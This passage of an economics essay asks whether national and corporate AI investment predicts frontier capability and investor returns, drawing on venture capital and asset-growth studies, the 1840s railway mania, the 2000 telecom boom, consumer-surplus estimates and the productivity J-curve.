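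*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers also have to pay for the failed experiments that come before a successful run. A government with $200 million for a national model could probably train something like last year's open models, but it couldn't expect to produce a leading one.

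The best reason to take past investment seriously as a predictor of capability is that a country below a certain level of funding has almost no chance of producing a frontier model. Above that threshold, extra money helps, but skill, access to chips and other people's research can outweigh it. The threshold applies to companies more than to countries. A country with $20 billion spread over 2,000 start-ups may have no frontier developer, even though the same sum could pay for one if it all went to a single company.

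Leading AI models can also be hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and Britain, because the company has its headquarters in London and an American owner. British researchers helped produce some of the world's best models with money that counts as American.

### Better predictors than money

Installed computing power is a better predictor than funding because it leaves out money that a start-up spends on salespeople or hasn't spent yet. It also reflects export controls, which a dollar figure doesn't. The most useful measure would count the computing power each developer can use, including what it rents abroad, and show how much goes to research. A national total can hide a shortage, since a thousand companies with 100 chips each can't train the models that one company with 100,000 can.

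Computing power also limits how much work a country's models can do, whatever their test scores. Thezvi points out that Kimi K3's benchmark results all come from its maximum-effort setting, which usually produces much more text than rival models do in similar tests. A developer short of chips can get an excellent score this way but be unable to offer that quality to millions of users.

The simplest way to predict a country's test scores over the next year or so is to look at how far behind it is now. At the end of 2025, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, which was close to CAISI's two estimates for 2026, six and eight months. The American lead in private investment grew from 9-fold in 2023 to 23-fold in 2025. Under the formula above, that implies a lag growing from about 12 months to 17, but no such increase had occurred by the middle of 2026.

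## Whether past investment predicts returns

A country can turn its spending into leading AI models and still earn little from them. Investors get a return only if customers pay more than the models and data centres cost, and competition between developers may keep prices too low for that. The country gains its own investors' profits, plus whatever its people and companies gain from using AI. Users in other countries can benefit just as much without having funded the investment.

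Suppose investors in one country spend $10 billion on a data centre that lasts five years. They expect it to bring in $3 billion a year after running costs, but rivals build data centres too, prices fall, and the investors get $1.5 billion a year. The service is worth $2 billion a year more to its users than they pay for it, and 40% of that benefit goes to users in the investors' country.

| Over five years | Gain or loss |
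|---|---|
| Investors | −$2.5 billion |
| Users at home | +$4 billion |
| The country as a whole | +$1.5 billion |
| Users abroad | +$6 billion |
| The world | +$7.5 billion |

The investors lose a quarter of their money, but the country still gains overall. If only 20% of the benefit went to domestic users, the country would lose $0.5 billion, although the world would gain as much as before. Finance research deals almost entirely with investors, so it can't show whether a boom was good for the country that paid for it.

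### More money, higher prices

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, studied how money flowing into venture capital funds affects the price of start-ups. This effect is hard to measure because money also flows in when start-ups have better prospects, which would raise prices anyway. To separate the two, they used data on money flowing into leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities often put more into both kinds of fund at once, so buyout money helps predict venture money but has little to do with the prospects of new start-ups.

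*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes a study of over 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995. Doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7–20%, but the more expensive start-ups were no more successful in the end. An investor who paid $10 million for a stake worth $30 million seven years later would earn 17% a year. Paying 20% more for the same stake would reduce the return to 14% a year.

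The delay between venture capital investments and their returns makes booms worse. Successful investments usually take seven to ten years to pay off, so pension funds that judge venture capital by its recent returns are judging start-ups chosen most of a decade earlier. Janeway and colleagues explain that good past returns therefore attract money long after the opportunities that produced them. Robinson finds that heavy fundraising by private equity funds tends to precede low payouts from those funds and low stock market returns. The same delay means nobody will know the full return on the record AI funding of 2025 until well into the 2030s.

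Start-ups that raise money in a boom also differ from those that raise it in quieter times. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004, and ranked the quarters by how many start-ups received their first funding in each. Start-ups funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th). But among the start-ups that went public, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on their first day of trading, when the median value for the whole group was $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

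This is partly because new technologies attract money and are risky in themselves. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout money as Gompers and Lerner did, and found that plentiful capital by itself also pushed investors towards riskier ideas. They didn't calculate whether the bigger successes made up for the extra failures. Their results suggest only experienced investors came out ahead, because less experienced investors' successes were no larger in busy quarters. The rest of society may have done better than the investors, since a useful invention can outlive the company that made it.

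### Companies that expand fast

Established companies that invest heavily also tend to earn lower returns for their shareholders. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, compared American companies' capital expenditure, as a share of sales, with each company's own average over the previous three years. Between 1973 and 1996, shares in the companies with the largest increases returned about 2 percentage points a year less than shares in those with the largest cuts. The effect was stronger at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers could spend most freely.

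In *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) found a much larger effect with a broader measure, the growth of a company's total assets. They sorted American companies into ten groups by asset growth each year from 1968 to 2003. Over the following year, the fastest-growing tenth earned 10.4% less than their risk would justify and the slowest-growing tenth earned 9.1% more, according to the summary in *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (Fu, 2014). The gap was 19.5 points, or 8.4 points when companies were weighted by size. In a follow-up, *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2015) reported that it lasted up to five years.

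Fu thinks the gap has little to do with investment. Many companies in the slowest-growing group were failing, and the standard data file omits the final month's return for over 90% of the shares that exchanges remove from trading. Those missing returns averaged −38.3%, and once he includes them, the shrinking companies no longer do unusually well. The fast-growing companies still do badly, but about 84% of their growth came from borrowing and selling new shares, and earlier studies had found that companies do badly after raising a lot of outside money. Without the growth funded this way, the link between growth and returns is no longer reliable.

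For AI, this means the source of the money matters. The largest technology companies used to build data centres from their own earnings, and Fu's results give little reason to expect poor returns from that. Those results are more worrying for the companies that now borrow to build. The typical company in the fastest-growing group more than doubled its assets in a year, so it is more like a young data centre company than Microsoft.

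Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018), in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models*, find that the effect persists in data up to 2016. They also warn against using asset growth as a measure of investment. A company that pays cash for a building has invested, but its total assets haven't grown.

### Did investors make a mistake?

One explanation for poor returns after heavy investment is that investors and managers were too optimistic. Another is that investors were willing to accept a lower return, so companies went ahead with less profitable projects. In that case, investment rises and average returns later fall, as everyone expected.

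Market-wide data give this second explanation some support. *Profitability, Asset Investment, and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2022) finds that profitability and asset growth together help predict the return on the whole stock market, as a model based on required returns implies. Fu also cites research showing that the asset growth effect is stronger in more developed stock markets. This counts against the explanation based on mistakes, because mistakes should be rarer in those markets.

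Company earnings help distinguish the two explanations. If investors had just accepted a lower return, earnings after a boom should be about as good as they expected. Arif and Lee find that high corporate investment is followed by disappointing earnings as well as low share returns, which points to overoptimism. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) applies their work to today's market and treats high corporate investment as a reason for caution about shares.

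A fall in required returns from 8% to 5% can explain a gap of 3 points between companies, but not one of 19.5. The gap that Titman, Wei and Xie found is small enough to come from either cause. A low required return is a weak explanation for the AI boom of 2026, because real interest rates have been rising.

Janeway and colleagues describe a third possibility, based on a 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi, that share prices can boom and crash even when investors are rational throughout. While a new technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only the people who invested in it, and they can spread that risk by holding other assets. Once the whole economy adopts it, nobody can avoid the risk, so investors require a higher return and share prices fall.

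### Railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is a well-documented case of investors losing money on something useful. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the government's budget was about £50 million. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares this to investing more than $1 trillion in the American economy of 2009, or about 7% of GDP. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares, which had cost £50 and risen to £120, were worth £20 by then.

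The new lines cost more than their promoters had promised and earned less. The figures below come from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, except for the last row, which follows from the other two:

| | Promised | Achieved by new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per mile | About £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Yearly revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5–5% |

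Running costs came out of that revenue. One company, the East Anglian, had told Parliament to expect them to be 37% of revenue. At that rate, the new lines earned about 1.6–3.1% a year on their construction cost, while British government bonds paid around 3% with far less risk.

The public did much better out of the railways than investors did. The length of line in service tripled between 1844 and 1851, from 2,240 miles to 6,890. Revenue per mile fell by about a third, but total revenue still doubled, from roughly £7 million to £15 million, so people were using the railways far more. In 1855 *The Economist* praised the railways as engineering but called them "great failures" commercially.

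High spending late in the railway boom was poor evidence of confidence. Investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, although share prices had collapsed. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was about half the size of the later one and turned out well for investors. Its share prices also collapsed at first, but the lines became profitable within a few years. The same technology in the same country therefore produced good returns after one boom and terrible returns after the next. Odlyzko thinks the first success helped cause the later failure, because investors learned from it to ignore warnings.

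### Telecoms around 2000

American companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks during the internet boom, about 1% of a year's GDP. European phone companies paid a similar sum for licences to use radio frequencies for 3G mobile service. Odlyzko calls these the two biggest real investment disasters of the period. But the licence fees went to governments, so taxpayers gained most of what the phone companies' shareholders lost.

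The fibre stayed in use after its owners failed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, and the network kept carrying traffic. The new owner could charge less because it didn't have to recover the original cost of the cables.

Some investors in the internet boom did very well. Janeway and colleagues report that venture funds paid out less than $4 billion to their backers in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, around the market's peak. Many of the losses fell on people who bought shares from these earlier investors. A single figure for investors' returns doesn't show this difference. Today's early backers of AI start-ups may likewise do better than people who buy shares when those companies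 go public.

### Is AI different?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, equal to about 2.3% of American GDP, though some of the money goes to other countries and some is unrelated to AI. As a share of GDP, that is more than twice what the fibre networks cost, but about a third of what British investors put into railways in 1847.

AI equipment won't last as long as railways or fibre. If an AI company fails in 2027, a buyer may get only a few good years out of its chips. AI investors therefore have less time to earn their money back, and a crash would leave the public with less useful infrastructure.

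To recover one year's purchases and give investors their required return, the four companies would need to earn about $145 billion a year after running costs if the equipment lasts six years, or about $225 billion if it lasts three. This rough calculation assumes that all $730 billion goes to AI, that 65% of it buys equipment, and that investors require 8% a year.

AI developers' revenue is much smaller than that, but it is growing fast. Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue in early 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's had reached almost $50 billion by September. By contrast, railways' revenue per mile fell from 1845 to 1850. The cloud companies also earn money from other AI customers and from using AI in their own products, so the developers' revenue is only part of the income that has to cover the cost.

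Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a past year's costs. A company whose annualised revenue grows at a steady percentage rate from $8 billion to $25 billion over a year takes in about $15 billion that year. OpenAI's $16.3 billion of computing costs in 2025 could therefore have exceeded its revenue for the year, even if its annualised revenue was above $16.3 billion by the end of the year.

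About half of that $16.3 billion went on research and half on running models for users. Optimists can treat the research as investment that will pay off later, which makes the existing business look much healthier. Sceptics can reply that a developer has to repeat the research every year, because its customers will leave once a rival has a better model. If so, research is closer to a running cost, and a developer may never be able to stop spending on it and collect the profits.

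### What users gain

Many people use AI free of charge, so revenue misses much of its value to them. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Stanford HAI reports a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that estimated it by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month:

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
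|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| American users | 95 million | 115 million |
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $125 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total per year | $112 billion | $172 billion |

The average is eleven times the median, so the total depends heavily on a minority of people who named very large sums. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion a year. The true total could well be near $172 billion, since some people rely on AI for their work, but small errors in their answers would change the estimate a lot.

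The number of users is also uncertain. The study assumes that 56% of American adults use generative AI, but Stanford HAI also publishes a ranking of countries that puts American adoption at 28.3%. If there were half as many users and each got the same value on average, the benefit would be about $87 billion. The average would probably be higher, though, because the people left out would mostly be occasional users.

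Even the lower figures compare well with what American users pay. Stanford HAI cites research by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators have historically kept only about 3% of the total benefit of major technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, most of its benefit will go to the public rather than to shareholders.

The benefits also reach countries that invested little. In the same ranking, 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, more than twice the American share, although Singapore's AI companies raised only about $1.8 billion in private investment in 2025.

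### The productivity J-curve

If AI is useful, it should eventually raise productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why official figures may show productivity falling at first. Companies that adopt a new technology have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. This is investment, because the benefits come later, but statisticians mostly don't record it as an asset.

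Take a company with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. For one year it moves ten of them from their usual jobs to redesigning its work around AI:

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10 million | $9 million | $10.5 million |
| Unrecorded investment | None | $1 million | None |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Output per worker with the investment included | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

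Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by almost 17%, while actual productivity stays level and then rises by 5%. On a graph, the recorded figures dip and then climb in a J shape. The later rise also makes the company look more efficient than it is, because part of its output comes from an uncounted asset.

The three economists applied this reasoning to earlier computer technology in the United States. When they included unrecorded investment connected with hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. Productivity here means output relative to both capital and labour. The result supports their reasoning, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for AI.

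*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth is respectable by postwar standards but at the low end of the range for the past two years. The latest figures therefore show no clear dip or jump, and productivity growth has not sped up as AI spending has risen sharply.

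Supporters of the J-curve can argue that companies are still reorganising. Stanford HAI reports gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but in almost every business function, fewer than a tenth of organisations had deployed AI agents widely in 2025. The argument is consistent with both weak productivity now and strong productivity later, so testing it requires a date by which productivity should rise, or direct evidence of how much companies are spending on retraining and reorganisation. If growth is still about 2% several years after companies have finished adopting AI, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation.

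### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less confident in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Another fall on 4 December left it slightly lower. Shares in chip companies did worse, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and political opposition to data centres.

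Lower share prices don't have to mean lower expected profits. A simple formula for the value of a share is

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, a share is worth 25 times its payout. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.28 percentage points in one week of November. If the required return rose by the same amount, the share would be worth 23.4 times its payout, a fall of 6.5%. Higher interest rates could therefore explain a good part of the Nasdaq's fall, but a 25% fall in chip shares probably also reflects doubts about future sales.

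The falls are small compared with the 64% that railway shares lost, and they are weak evidence of who will turn out to be right. Railway shares also fell sharply in the 1830s, before those lines became profitable.

### Optimists and sceptics

The optimists' best evidence is revenue growth. AI developers' revenue rose from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year in about three years, and OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between early 2026 and September. If that growth continues for even two more years, the sums needed to justify today's data centres will start to look achievable. Companies have barely begun to use AI agents, so revenue has plenty of room to grow.

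Sceptics can accept that AI will satisfy its users and still doubt that investors will profit. Railway revenue doubled, but shareholders still lost most of their money because the companies had tripled the network. EconoFact calls this a profitability bust, in which the economic gains are real but companies can't turn enough of them into profit to pay for the investment. AI developers compete hard, and the price of a given quality of AI output has been falling by more than 90% a year, so revenue can keep growing only if customers buy far more each year or pay for better models.

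The sceptics have the stronger case on investors' returns, since heavy investment has more often come before poor returns than good ones. But the evidence isn't strong enough to predict a loss, and the research on asset growth mostly concerns companies unlike the biggest spenders on AI. The optimists have a better case about users, who gain from the price competition that threatens investors. If AI follows the pattern of the 1840s railways, American shareholders will bear much of the loss, and many of the people who benefit will live in countries that invested very little.
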